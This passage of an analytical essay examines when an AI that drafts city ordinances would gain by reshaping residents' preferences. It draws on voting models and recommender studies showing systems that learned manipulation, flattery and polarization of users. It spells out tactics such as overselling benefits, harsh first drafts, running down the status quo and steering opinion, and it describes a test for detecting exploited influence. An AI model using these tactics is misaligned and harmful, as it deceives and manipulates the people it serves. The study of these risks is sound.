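| 0.4 | 4 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 0.93 |
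| 0.8 | never | none is enough |

A drafter that already gets four in five of its proposals passed gains nothing from this campaign. The incentive to reshape voters' preferences is therefore strongest where adapting proposals to those preferences fails, as it can for some common reasons.

People's wants may conflict, and results from the investment game suggest that the more their interests diverge, the less there is to gain from searching for a better proposal. The AI's scheme won 64.5 per cent of the vote against its strongest rival when all the players started with equal amounts of money, and 54.5 per cent with moderate inequality. When one player started with far more than the others, it won 47.4 per cent, which is not reliably different from a tie. The rival was a good scheme too, so a tie doesn't mean that the players were unhappy with the AI's rules. Drivers and bus passengers may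 already have been offered the best possible compromise. If it passes only half the time, the drafter can do better only by changing what one of the two groups wants.

People may also want more than any policy can deliver. If residents want free parking, empty streets and no new taxes, no ordinance can give them all three. The drafter can keep proposing ordinances that disappoint them, or it can get them to expect less.

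A city that wants an AI to draft policy probably wants policy on traffic, housing and taxes, and would assign the topics. The drafter therefore probably couldn't avoid both problems by filling every ballot with proposals that nobody minds, such as benches. A drafter with a more useful job can rely less on such proposals.

The drafter may also lack accurate information about what people want. Koster and colleagues trained one of their systems on simulated players that only maximized their own returns. When players started with unequal sums, it wrote a scheme that paid mainly the three poorer players in each group and neglected the richest. With real people, the richest player quickly stopped contributing and everyone lost money, although the scheme should have appealed to three players in four. Overall, 57.2 per cent of players preferred the scheme based on realistic simulated players.

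People's preferences can also change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested whether language models can track a user's preferences over months of generated conversation, in which life events change those preferences without the user saying so. All 25 frontier models chose the outdated preference more often than chance errors would explain, and adding memory or retrieval tools did not fix this. The test covered assistants serving individuals, but in a city of thousands, many such mistakes would cancel out. They would not cancel out if the same event, such as a jump in the price of petrol, affected everyone at once.

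Another problem with the objection is that the drafter can accommodate residents' preferences and shape them at the same time. It can propose the ordinance that residents currently like best and attach an explanation that makes them easier to please later. Even a drafter that is very good at accommodation can add some shaping whenever that takes little effort. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports simulations in which language models trained on users' approval learned targeted manipulation to get it. Those models could presumably have earned approval by being helpful too, but that did not prevent them from learning to manipulate.

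### What a longer horizon does

In the example with three rounds of shaping, the drafter had a reason to change residents' preferences only if its horizon was long enough. Carroll and colleagues found that earlier researchers disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. Some wanted to keep systems short-sighted to avoid incentives to influence people, while others had examples in which a horizon of a single step created those incentives. Both groups were right, because lengthening the horizon has three separate effects.

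A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Wearing down the opponents of a parking charge took nine months of defeats. A drafter trained over three rounds at a time can't carry out a plan that long in training, so it can't learn there that the plan works. It can still use any kind of influence that takes only one or two rounds.

A longer horizon can also let the AI gain more from influencing people than it loses. This happened with Bob at the third step and with the city's residents at the sixth round. The AI could change them from the beginning, but with fewer rounds its gains would not have made up for its losses.

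The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can bring later losses caused by influence into the reward. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait gets more clicks at first, but disillusioned users click less afterwards. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step will always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will choose real news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

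Language models have shown the same short-sighted behaviour. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings given right after the conversation and a second on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model played the customers during training, and 200 people then tested the assistants. Right after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether the product they had chosen met their requirements, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Buyers regretted their decisions 64 per cent of the time with the first assistant and 23 per cent with the second.

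When residents vote on a new parking charge before it takes effect, the drafter's reward depends on what they expect the charge to do, so it gains by exaggerating the benefits. If the same residents vote again a month later, after seeing what the charge actually does, the drafter may lose votes for having exaggerated.

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2025 with an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It withdrew the update and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. That amounts to lengthening the horizon, which should discourage flattery that people come to resent but not flattery that they come to like. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that a horizon long enough to discourage a recommender from using clickbait might also be long enough for it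 to learn to make users addicted.

Adding an oversold explanation to the earlier example shows how the two dangers compare. Suppose exaggerating an ordinance's benefits raises its chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.7, but residents then trust the drafter less, so every later proposal passes with probability 0.4. The drafter gains 0.2 once and loses 0.1 in every later round. With unlimited rounds, the drafter gains overall from exaggerating if its discount factor is below about 0.67. It gains from three rounds of shaping if its discount factor is above about 0.74. Between those values, the drafter does best by being honest and leaving people's opinions alone.

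That safe range is narrow and depends entirely on the numbers. If the shaping campaign took two rounds instead of three, it would beat accommodation at any discount factor above about 0.63. No discount factor would then be safe, because at least one of the two tricks would always beat accommodation. A designer who knew all these figures could choose the horizon accordingly, but nobody knows them for a real public, and a drafter would have many more than two tricks.

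Some kinds of influence are worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. Carroll and colleagues constructed a case in which influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Doing nothing gives 1 per step. Influence is the better choice for horizons from 6 to 15 steps and the worse one for shorter or longer horizons. A campaign that excites residents at first and gradually makes them tired of the subject might follow this pattern, if the drafter could not stop it once it began.

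The drafter's incentives also depend on whether its work has a known end. In the clickbait example, a system with a fixed last step shows real news until that step and then shows clickbait, because it has no later clicks to lose. A drafter whose contract ends in December would have the same reason to be honest until its final ordinance and then oversell it.

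## How the status quo and citizens' expectations affect the gain

Even in its last ordinance before its contract ends, a drafter can't get voters to approve whatever it wants, because residents compare each draft with what they will have if they reject it. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much this comparison limits a proposer. Their agenda-setter model describes officials who want bigger budgets than voters do and who alone decide what goes on the ballot. It needs little change to cover an AI drafter with a policy goal.

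### The most that voters will accept

Put every possible traffic policy on a line, with policies that favour cars on the left and restrictions on cars on the right. Each voter has an ideal point and likes a policy less the further it lies from that point in either direction. Let m be the median voter's ideal and q the status quo, and suppose q lies to the left of m. The median voter will accept any proposal that is at least as close to m as q is, which means anything from q to

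2m − q

The most restrictive policy the median voter will accept is as far above their ideal point, m, as the status quo, q, is below it. Everyone to the right of the median voter will accept it too, so it has a majority. A drafter that wants cars restricted as much as possible will therefore propose it. If m is 0 and q is −3, the policy becomes 3. The median voter is then as dissatisfied as before, but because cars are restricted too much instead of too little.

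If the median resident's favourite charge is 50 cents, the model predicts that a one-dollar charge could barely pass in the city with free parking.

| Median voter's ideal (m) | Status quo (q) | Highest policy the drafter can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | −3 | 5 |
| 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the median voter's ideal by one point gains the drafter two points, because it shifts the middle of the acceptable range and also puts the status quo further away. Making the status quo one point worse gains only one. A drafter that could do either with the same effort would choose to change people's preferences.

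The drafter may not need to do either if the status quo is bad enough. For example, if its goal is 2 and the status quo is −3, it can reach that goal without changing public opinion. But if residents already have the policy that the median voter likes best, the drafter can get nothing more without changing opinion.

Romer and Rosenthal later studied school budget votes in Oregon, where a district received an amount fixed by law if voters rejected its budget. In some districts that amount was too small to keep the schools open, and these districts tended to spend more, as the model predicts. A drafter could create a similar threat by writing expiry dates into its ordinances. If the city's car parks must close when their rules lapse in December, residents will accept terms in November that they would otherwise reject.

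### When each ordinance becomes the next status quo

Each policy that passes becomes the status quo for the next vote, which changes how much the drafter gains from persuasion. Suppose a policy of 3 has passed and the median voter's ideal is still 0. The drafter wants more than 3, but residents won't accept more, even if it persuades the median voter to move from 0 to 1. Before the first vote, the same shift would have let the drafter pass a policy two points higher. Residents may well now want to go back to 1, but only the drafter can propose it. Persuasion doesn't help the drafter until the median voter's ideal passes 3, and even at 4 the drafter can get only 5.

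The drafter can therefore exploit a bad status quo only once, and it gains more if it changes residents' minds first. When an explanation works immediately, the drafter can do both in the same round, because residents read the explanation before they vote. When persuasion takes a month to work, the drafter has to choose which to do first. The next table assumes that the drafter's reward each round equals the policy in force, and that one round of persuasion permanently moves the median voter from 0 to 1.

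| Rounds | Propose 3 at once | Persuade for one round, then propose 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 17 |
| 10 | 30 | 42 |

Waiting pays from the fifth round. With no last round, the break-even condition worked out earlier requires a discount factor above 0.75.

By contrast, a drafter that earns a point for every proposal that passes does better to move policy slowly toward the median voter's ideal. Each successful proposal has to be closer to that ideal than the last one, so once policy reaches it, nothing else on the subject can pass. Suppose residents' ideals are spread evenly from −5 to 5, and policies are whole numbers.

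| Round | One leap | Small steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 to 0, 65% yes | −3 to −2, 75% yes |
| 2 | 0 to 1, 45% yes, fails | −2 to −1, 65% yes |
| 3 | 0 to 1, 45% yes, fails | −1 to 0, 55% yes |

The small steps win three votes instead of one, and their average share of the vote is higher. Residents would have preferred to get the whole reform in March.

After the third step, even the patient drafter can pass another change only if the median voter's ideal moves, in either direction. If opinion swung from 0 to 1 and back every month, the drafter could pass a change every month. A drafter rewarded for passing proposals therefore gains when opinion keeps changing, whereas one with a policy goal does better if opinion moves in one direction and stays there.

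### More than one issue

This assumes that policies lie on a single line. When a proposal can affect several groups differently, there is usually no median policy that beats every other, and the drafter may not have to change anyone's mind. Suppose three neighbourhoods of equal size each receive $4 million a year from parking revenue, and the drafter wants the money for a traffic-control centre.

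| | North | Centre | South | Traffic-control centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| After vote 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| After vote 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| After vote 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Two of the three neighbourhoods gain each time, so each proposal passes. After three votes, every neighbourhood has less than it started with. Richard McKelvey proved a general result of this kind in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976). If there are two or more issues, no policy beats all others, and people vote for whichever option they prefer at the time, someone who controls the agenda can usually move from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes.

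That proviso matters a great deal. In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (2011), Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong model legislators who look ahead, one of whom has the permanent right to propose. A member who helps strip a colleague of money can see that she may be next, so members have a reason to protect each other's shares. As a result, the proposer can end up with less than it would get from a single vote. In the city, North and Centre would reject the first proposal if they foresaw the third.

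In other published models with a carried-over status quo, the right to propose passes from one legislator to another. In David Baron's *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs* (1996), policy lies on a line and moves towards the median legislator's ideal over time. The drafter in the one-issue example could hold policy at 3 only because nobody else could write a proposal. But rotating the right to propose doesn't help much when legislators are dividing money. Anastassios Kalandrakis showed in *A Three-Player Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Game* (2004) that three legislators who divide a dollar each period can reach an equilibrium in which, eventually, each period's proposer takes the whole dollar.

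Changing tastes can also make voters more cautious. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016), by Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper, models two parties whose preferences shift over time and who must agree to change a policy. Each may refuse a change it would like today because it fears being stuck with it after circumstances change. If both parties are patient enough, policy may never change. Residents who expect the drafter never to propose a repeal have the same reason to vote no. A drafter that keeps changing residents' tastes to create new proposals could therefore see those proposals rejected, at least if residents notice.

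Preferences in these models stay fixed or shift for reasons unrelated to the proposer, so none of them measures the gain from persuasion. The figures above come from changing m by hand in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

### How a retreat can look good

So far, we have assumed that residents compare a proposal with the status quo. They may also compare it with what they expected, so a drafter can make it look better by leading them to expect something worse. In the closest formal treatment, *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (2023), Grillo and Prato ask how human leaders who weaken democratic institutions can become more popular when most citizens dislike what they are doing.

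Their model has one leader and many citizens, and the order of events matters.

1. The leader either respects a democratic norm or challenges it, for instance by threatening a court. Citizens don't know how extreme the leader is.
2. Citizens see the challenge and work out what to expect. Some leaders who make such a threat go all the way, so citizens expect a fairly bad outcome. That expectation becomes their reference point.
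3. The leader decides how far to go. The severity d can be anything from a minimum δ (delta), which is a partial retreat, up to 1, which is full escalation.
4. Citizens compare the outcome with their reference point and decide whether to support the leader.

A citizen's total satisfaction v has two parts:

v = u + η(u − ū)

Here u is how good the outcome is for her, ū is how good she expected it to be, and η (eta) is the weight she gives to the difference. If citizens expect severity d₁ and get d, the model works out as though the leader had chosen a severity of

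d + η(d − d₁)

This felt severity can be negative. Suppose η is 1, the mildest challenge has severity 0.3, and citizens expect 0.8. If the leader retreats to 0.3, the felt severity is 0.3 − (0.8 − 0.3), or −0.2, and citizens respond as if the norm had grown stronger. The next table applies Grillo and Prato's formula for support to these numbers and an invented spread of political views.

| What the leader does | Support if expectations don't matter | Support if they do |
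|---|---|---|
| Respects the norm | 50% | 50% |
| Challenges it, then retreats | 41% | 60% |
| Challenges it, then escalates fully | 30% | 28% |

The leader gains from the challenge *because* most citizens dislike it. If they didn't mind, they would have nothing to be relieved about.

Grillo and Prato call leaders who do this "opportunistic authoritarians". The strategy works only if citizens care enough about the gap between outcome and expectation. Leaders begin to retreat to create relief when η reaches δ/(2 − δ), which is about 0.18 in the example, but the retreat raises support above 50 per cent only if η is more than 0.6. Citizens also have to form their reference point after the challenge and before the leader decides how far to go. The threat couldn't lower expectations they had already settled, and there would be no gap if they settled them after the decision.

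Citizens must also be uncertain about what the leader wants. Leaders in the model try the strategy more often as this uncertainty grows, and when it is high enough, even some who prefer to respect democratic norms will challenge them. Grillo and Prato connect this to the decline of parties with firm programmes, which used to give voters a rough idea of what a leader would do.

Stronger checks and balances, such as courts, make a partial retreat less harmful because less of the challenge survives. This can make leaders more likely to issue a challenge but less likely to carry it out in full. Political polarization can have the opposite effect. When citizens' support barely responds to what a leader does, their relief at a retreat wins the leader few supporters, so there may be fewer bluffs. But public disapproval also does less to stop a leader who intends to follow through.

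Approval ratings in two real cases roughly followed the predicted dip and recovery. In August 2019 Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, had Parliament suspended for five weeks. Polls found 30 per cent of the public in favour and 46 per cent against. His net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) fell from −7 in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled the suspension unlawful, Johnson accepted the ruling, and by the end of October his net approval was +2. In Turkey in 2019, the authorities annulled an opposition victory in Istanbul's mayoral election, and President Erdoğan later accepted a second defeat. Over the same period his net approval went from −2.2 to −6.6 and then to +1.3.

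These cases are weak evidence for the mechanism. Johnson also reached a Brexit deal that October, which was what his supporters most wanted, and he retreated because a court had ruled against him. In Grillo and Prato's Polish example, the governing party's support fell from about 40 per cent to 35, then recovered only to 38 after it dropped an unpopular abortion bill. Grillo and Prato do consider other explanations. If leaders were only testing how much the public would tolerate, a retreat should come with a sharp fall in popularity, which isn't what happened. If citizens had become numb to violations, leaders would have little reason to retreat.

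### A harsh first draft

An AI drafter could try the same thing with parking. It could publish a draft that charges three dollars an hour on every street in the city, wait for residents to object, and then put a one-dollar charge for the centre on the ballot. Residents who had expected to pay three dollars may see the smaller charge as a relief.

But relief doesn't necessarily win a yes-or-no vote. Grillo and Prato's citizens judge a leader against a fixed standard, while residents choose between two policies. A resident who expected something terrible will be relieved by the one-dollar charge, and she will be just as ready to feel relieved by free parking. In the formula, her preference for the charge over the status quo is

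(1 + η)(u of the charge − u of the status quo)

and the reference point has dropped out. If she preferred free parking before the harsh draft, she still does.

The reference point matters again if residents judge money and parking spaces separately and feel losses more strongly than gains. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin allow for both in the theory of expectations that Grillo and Prato build on. Suppose paying the one-dollar charge lowers a driver's satisfaction by 1 unit and easier parking raises it by 0.8, so she slightly opposes the charge. Suppose also that each unit counts double when it is a gain compared with what she expected and triple when it is a loss.

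If she expected to keep parking for free, paying the dollar is a loss that counts as 3 and easier parking is a gain that counts as 1.6, so she votes no. If the harsh draft has led her to expect a three-dollar charge and plenty of spaces, refusing the one-dollar charge saves her a dollar she already expected to pay, which counts as 2. But it also takes away the easy parking she was counting on, which counts as 2.4, so she votes yes, although she doesn't like the charge any more than before.

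For this to work, she has to believe that the three-dollar charge could happen, and a public with a veto has good reason to doubt it. The charge would be more believable if residents were unsure how their neighbours would vote, or if the existing rules were about to expire. Residents would also have to be unsure about the drafter's incentives, because nobody would fear a three-dollar proposal if everyone knew that the drafter scored a point only when its proposals passed.

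Repetition makes the bluff even harder to sustain. In Grillo and Prato's model, a leader who retreats benefits because other leaders would not have. The city has only one drafter, and after it has backed down four or five times, residents will expect it to back down again. They will then expect the policy to be as severe as it turns out to be, so the retreat will bring no relief. To keep the threat credible, the drafter would sometimes have to put the harsh version on the ballot and accept likely defeat.

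An AI drafter would gain more from the tactic if its reward came from satisfaction surveys. Survey respondents don't choose between a policy and the status quo, so their relief counts in full, much as it does for a political leader.

### Starting harsh or starting mild

A competing theory about the best order comes from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025), which models a government passing a reform that could either be harmless or prepare the way for abuses. Citizens can't tell which, so they may keep supporting the government even though they oppose authoritarianism. A survey experiment in Poland supported the model. Uncertainty about the government's aims also matters here, but it favours a mild opening because citizens have little reason to be alarmed.

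Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, compared the two orders directly. In January 2024, 4,234 American adults read about an imaginary governor of their state who shared their views on four policy issues and, unless they were independents, their party. The governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote to recall the governor.

In three of the four groups, the governor committed the same six offences against democracy. An earlier sample had rated barring election officials from accepting non-profit money to help run elections as the least harmful, and proposing to abolish the state's bipartisan election commission as the most harmful. One group saw the offences in order from least to most harmful, another in the reverse order, and the third in a mixed order. In the fourth group, the governor did things that were controversial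 but not undemocratic, such as vetoing a bill.

| Order of actions | Chance of turning against the governor in a given period, compared with no offences |
|---|---|
| Increasing severity | 37% higher |
| Mixed | 43% higher |
| Decreasing severity | 81% higher |

The governor clearly fared worst when starting with the most serious offence. In that case, 52 per cent of respondents voted for removal immediately, compared with 30 per cent when the mildest offence came first. Of those who kept the governor after the most serious offence, a third changed their minds at the next one, even though it was slightly milder and should have been some relief. Yeung suggests that a shocking first act puts people on their guard, or that people add up offences until they reach a limit, which they reach sooner if the most serious comes first.

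The order had much more effect on when people turned against the governor than on whether they did. After all six actions, 18 to 19 per cent of respondents in each of the three groups had never voted for removal, compared with 40 per cent in the group without offences. The differences in severity were also small, with average harm ratings from 50 to 68 on a scale of 0 to 100.

This counts against the simple advice to start harsh and then ease off. Yeung's study is a less direct test of Grillo and Prato's mechanism, and Yeung did not design it to test any formal model. The governor never retreats, so respondents see one offence after another, while citizens in the model see a threat followed by less than they feared. Citizens in the model also judge only at the end, whereas respondents could act after the first offence, before any relief could arrive.

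A public that votes every month can also act early, so in that respect the experiment is closer to the drafter's situation than the model is. But residents can only reject the draft, not dismiss the drafter. After an opening proposal that would get a governor removed, the drafter loses only one round's reward and can propose something milder in April. If the city could dismiss the drafter for an outrageous proposal, a harsh opening would be much riskier.

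A mild first proposal has a different drawback for a drafter with a policy goal. If the status quo is −3 and the drafter begins with a reassuring −1, it can get at most 1 next, though it could have got 3 at once. It makes up the difference only if the small step changes what residents want, or if a proposal of 3 would have alarmed them into voting no.

### Running down the status quo

In the agenda-setter model, the median voter's willingness to accept a policy depends on how bad they *think* the status quo is. A drafter could therefore leave the rules alone and describe them as a failure. If it convinces residents that a status quo of −3 is as bad as −4, they will accept a policy of 4.

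Susan Stokes, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has studied leaders who do something similar to democratic institutions. In *Why Elected Leaders Subvert Democracy*, Stokes (2026) writes that the more familiar method, demonizing the opposition, risks making opposition voters angry enough to turn out. Leaders can avoid this by telling citizens that the courts or the electoral authority are already so corrupt that weakening them would be no loss, a tactic Stokes calls "trash-talking democracy". These leaders attack particular institutions but still present themselves as democrats, as she explained in Democracy Paradox's *Susan Stokes on Democratic Backsliders* (2025).

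The main evidence comes from Mexico under President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who held press conferences lasting hours every weekday. *Building Tolerance for Backsliding by Trash-Talking Democracy* (2025), by Lautaro Cella, Ipek Çınar, Stokes and Andres Uribe, combined a theory of the strategy named in its title with evidence from his presidency. Computer analysis of his speech showed that he spent more time disparaging institutions than criticizing the opposition. Stokes told Selcuk Gultasli in an interview (*Professor Stokes*) that his attacks on the courts and the electoral authority influenced even supporters of opposition parties to some degree. At the very least, they didn't rally to defend the institutions.

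Another study, *Restoring institutional confidence in backsliding democracies*, used survey experiments to test how the Mexican president's attacks on the electoral agency affected people's confidence in it. The attacks could lower confidence, but rebuttals from organizations that Mexicans regarded as above politics restored it, even among the president's supporters.

If talk of this kind provokes no backlash, it can lower expectations while the drafter gives up little or nothing in the current round, which is the loss that matters for the break-even condition. A harsh draft, by contrast, may lose the drafter a vote. López Obrador spent years complaining about unelected judges, and in 2025 Mexico began choosing all its federal judges by popular vote. But we can't tell from that sequence how much his speeches contributed.

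Confidence in an institution is also very different from a vote on a specific replacement. Most people have no direct experience of an electoral agency, but they know what it's like to look for a parking space, so a drafter might find it harder to mislead them about free parking. And Bor and Mazepus found little evidence that leaders can easily win people over to undemocratic proposals by justifying them in democratic terms.

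Disparaging existing rules also becomes harder for a drafter as its own ordinances become the status quo. The first ordinance it disparages is someone else's work, but by the third or fourth vote on the same subject, it has to tell the same residents that an ordinance it wrote and recommended was a mistake.

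## What kind of public the drafter would steer toward

Disparaging the current rules makes residents more open to any replacement, but a drafter that gains by changing opinion also has to steer it in some direction. Three studies suggest different directions. In one simulation, a recommender shifted its users toward tastes that made their choices easier to predict. In another, a recommender made partisan users more partisan. In a mathematical model of politics, a ruling elite keeps the public divided into two nearly equal groups.

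Researchers use "polarization" for both of the last two outcomes, but a public can be evenly split without being extreme, as when half a city mildly prefers trams and the other half mildly prefers buses. Opinion can also be extreme without being evenly split, for example if nine in ten residents would march for trams. Here, "polarized" means that the public's views have become more extreme.

None of this research is about an AI that drafts policy. The simulations are about recommender systems, and the political model is about human elites for whom AI makes persuasion cheaper.

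### A predictable public

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users to see where the users' preferences would end up. Each user's taste and each item's content is represented as a direction, like a compass bearing. Engagement is 1 when the two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. At each step, the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one. The user's taste then tends to shift toward one that would be easier to satisfy with what the feed seems to offer.

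The users start with tastes around 130 degrees. At two places on the circle, 80 and 270 degrees, users choose less randomly, so they more reliably pick items that suit them. This effect is stronger at 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement from users there, although it has to move them much further than to 80 degrees.

A recommender with a long horizon (a discount factor of 0.99) drove users away from their original tastes and gathered them in one small region. A short-sighted recommender (a discount factor of 0) moved them in the same direction, but less. Users shown a random feed mostly drifted the other way.

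| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by users' initial preferences | Judged by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column is users' total engagement with the items they chose. The other two rate the same items by users' initial preferences and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but its items were worth about nothing by users' initial preferences. The penalized system, which had the last two ratings added to its reward, got somewhat less engagement but showed people things they would have liked all along.

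A drafter rewarded for the number of ordinances that pass would gain from residents whose votes were easier to forecast, even if they liked its ordinances no better than before. Suppose it expects 53 per cent of residents to vote for an ordinance, and its errors follow a bell curve. If its forecasts are typically off by one point, the ordinance is almost certain to pass. If they are typically off by six points, it passes only about 69 per cent of the time. To make votes easier to forecast, the drafter might, for example, explain every ordinance in terms of what it would cost a household, until residents judged everything that way.

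A drafter rewarded by vote share has an expected score of 53 per cent in both cases. More predictable residents would help it only by making a popular proposal easier to find.

### A public of partisans

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that chooses among left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts. It makes 30 recommendations to a user and scores a point for each click. There are five users, who start with these chances of clicking:

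| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, when left-wing users see a right-wing post, they become more likely to click on left-wing posts, up to a probability of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, while centrist users don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the partisan users' reactions on studies in which people who saw a lot of content from the other side on social media became more partisan.

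The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it tried different posts to find out which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposite side, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. In the second half, it mostly showed posts from the user's own side. It polarized all four partisans this way, and gave the centrist what centrists like. It also used the three stages on partisan users who were not in its training.

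A rough calculation shows how this could increase clicks. If the strong-left user saw 30 left-wing posts, the expected total would be 12 clicks. Suppose instead that eight right-wing posts were enough to bring that user to the maximum. Those eight would get only 0.8 clicks, but the remaining 22 posts would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The actual gain seems to have been much smaller. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that recommended posts at random for the first ten steps and then stayed with whichever source had done best. It earned a similar reward, although it would have shown partisans only about three opposing posts. Yet the recommender learned to polarize people each time the researchers retrained it. A system may learn to change people even when it could earn about as much reward without changing them much.

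### A test for exploiting influence

Kasirzadeh and Evans also define what it means for a system to exploit its influence. Let π be the strategy that the system has learned. Let π′ be the strategy that the same training would have produced in a world where the system's actions had no effect on people's later preferences. The system exploits its influence if there is at least one situation s in which

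π(s) ≠ π′(s)

Engineers could apply this to a drafter by training it twice, once on simulated residents whose opinions respond to its ordinances and explanations, and once on residents whose opinions don't. If the first version opens with a three-dollar parking charge that is sure to fail, and the second never does, the first has probably learned that the defeat will affect later votes.

This comparison can reveal more than testing one trained drafter on residents with good and bad memories. That drafter may have learned habits that exploit its influence and keep them even when residents forget everything. The second drafter in Kasirzadeh and Evans's test could not have learned those habits, because its training would never have rewarded them.

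Even a single harmless difference is enough to fail the test. Two training runs may also differ by chance, so engineers would need several runs of each kind. They would have to use simulated residents, since nobody can switch off a drafter's influence on real ones. If the simulation leaves out a way that real people change, the test can't detect a drafter that exploits that kind of change.

### How the designer's choices set the direction

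In both experiments, the researchers built the environment so that influencing people could increase the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup where a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that not all real settings will have this property. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that opposing posts make people more partisan. The results show that standard learning methods can find a way to increase reward through influence when the environment contains one. They don't establish whether this would work on a real public, or how that public's preferences would change.

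A master's thesis by Sparr (2022), *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, shows how much the direction of steering depends on the reward. In its simulation, content close to a user's opinion attracts the user, and content far from it repels them. Users who see too little they like may leave. Sparr trained three recommenders that differed only in which clicks earned a point.

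| Clicks that earn a point | What happened to opinions | Posts clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Gathered around moderate left and moderate right | 60% | 15% |
| Far left and far right only | Moved to the two extremes | 59% | 18% |
| Centre, lean left and lean right only | Moved toward the centre | 51% | 23% |

The two recommenders with an incentive to move people got fewer clicks overall and lost more users. The one that polarized people lost about half of the users who started in the centre, because it had to move them furthest. Sparr sees these losses as a strong argument against using such a system commercially. A drafter scored on the ballots cast would be penalized less for driving people away.

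Simulations also differ on what polarizes people. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), users become polarized because the system keeps showing them content that matches their opinions. Occasionally showing them something different reduces polarization but also lowers engagement somewhat. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the opposing content is what polarizes users. Adding opposing arguments to a drafter's explanations would therefore make the public less polarized according to the first model and more polarized according to the second. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reviews this research and concludes that modelling choices strongly affect the outcomes.

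*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that AI chatbots significantly reduced polarization in two online trials with representative samples of Americans.

### An evenly split public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) comes closer to the drafter's situation, because its ruling elite can enact a policy only with the support of at least half the public. In each period there are two possible policies, and circumstances determine which one the elite wants. It gets a benefit H if it enacts that policy. It can first spend resources to change how many people support each policy, and each additional percentage point takes more than the last. The elite may want whatever is best for the public at the time.

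In the last period, the elite has no future to consider, so it buys only the support it needs. Suppose the benefit is 1 and the cost of moving a fraction x of the public is 25x². The largest shift worth paying for, Δ (delta), is the one whose cost equals the benefit:

25Δ² = 1, so Δ = 0.2

The elite will therefore move opinion by up to 20 percentage points. If at least 30 per cent of people already support its policy, it will raise support to exactly 50 per cent. If fewer do, it will give up.

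If the cost of persuasion falls by three quarters, to 6.25x², Δ is 0.4. The elite can then get its way with only 10 per cent of the public on its side at the start.

| Initial support | Cost of reaching 50% | Cost if persuasion is four times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 4.00 | 1.00 |

In an earlier period, the elite may also pay to *reduce* support for a policy it currently wants. Suppose the elite and 70 per cent of the public want to close the city centre to cars, but there is an even chance that the elite will want to reopen the streets next year. If 70 per cent still favoured the closure then, changing enough minds would cost 1, which is all the elite would gain by reopening the streets. If support were closer to 50 per cent, the elite could change course cheaply.

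| Support after this year's persuasion | Cost this year | Expected value next year | Total, including this year's benefit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (no change) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 63% | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The elite does best by lowering support to about 63 per cent. That still leaves a majority for the closure this year, and it makes public opinion easier to reverse if the elite later changes its mind.

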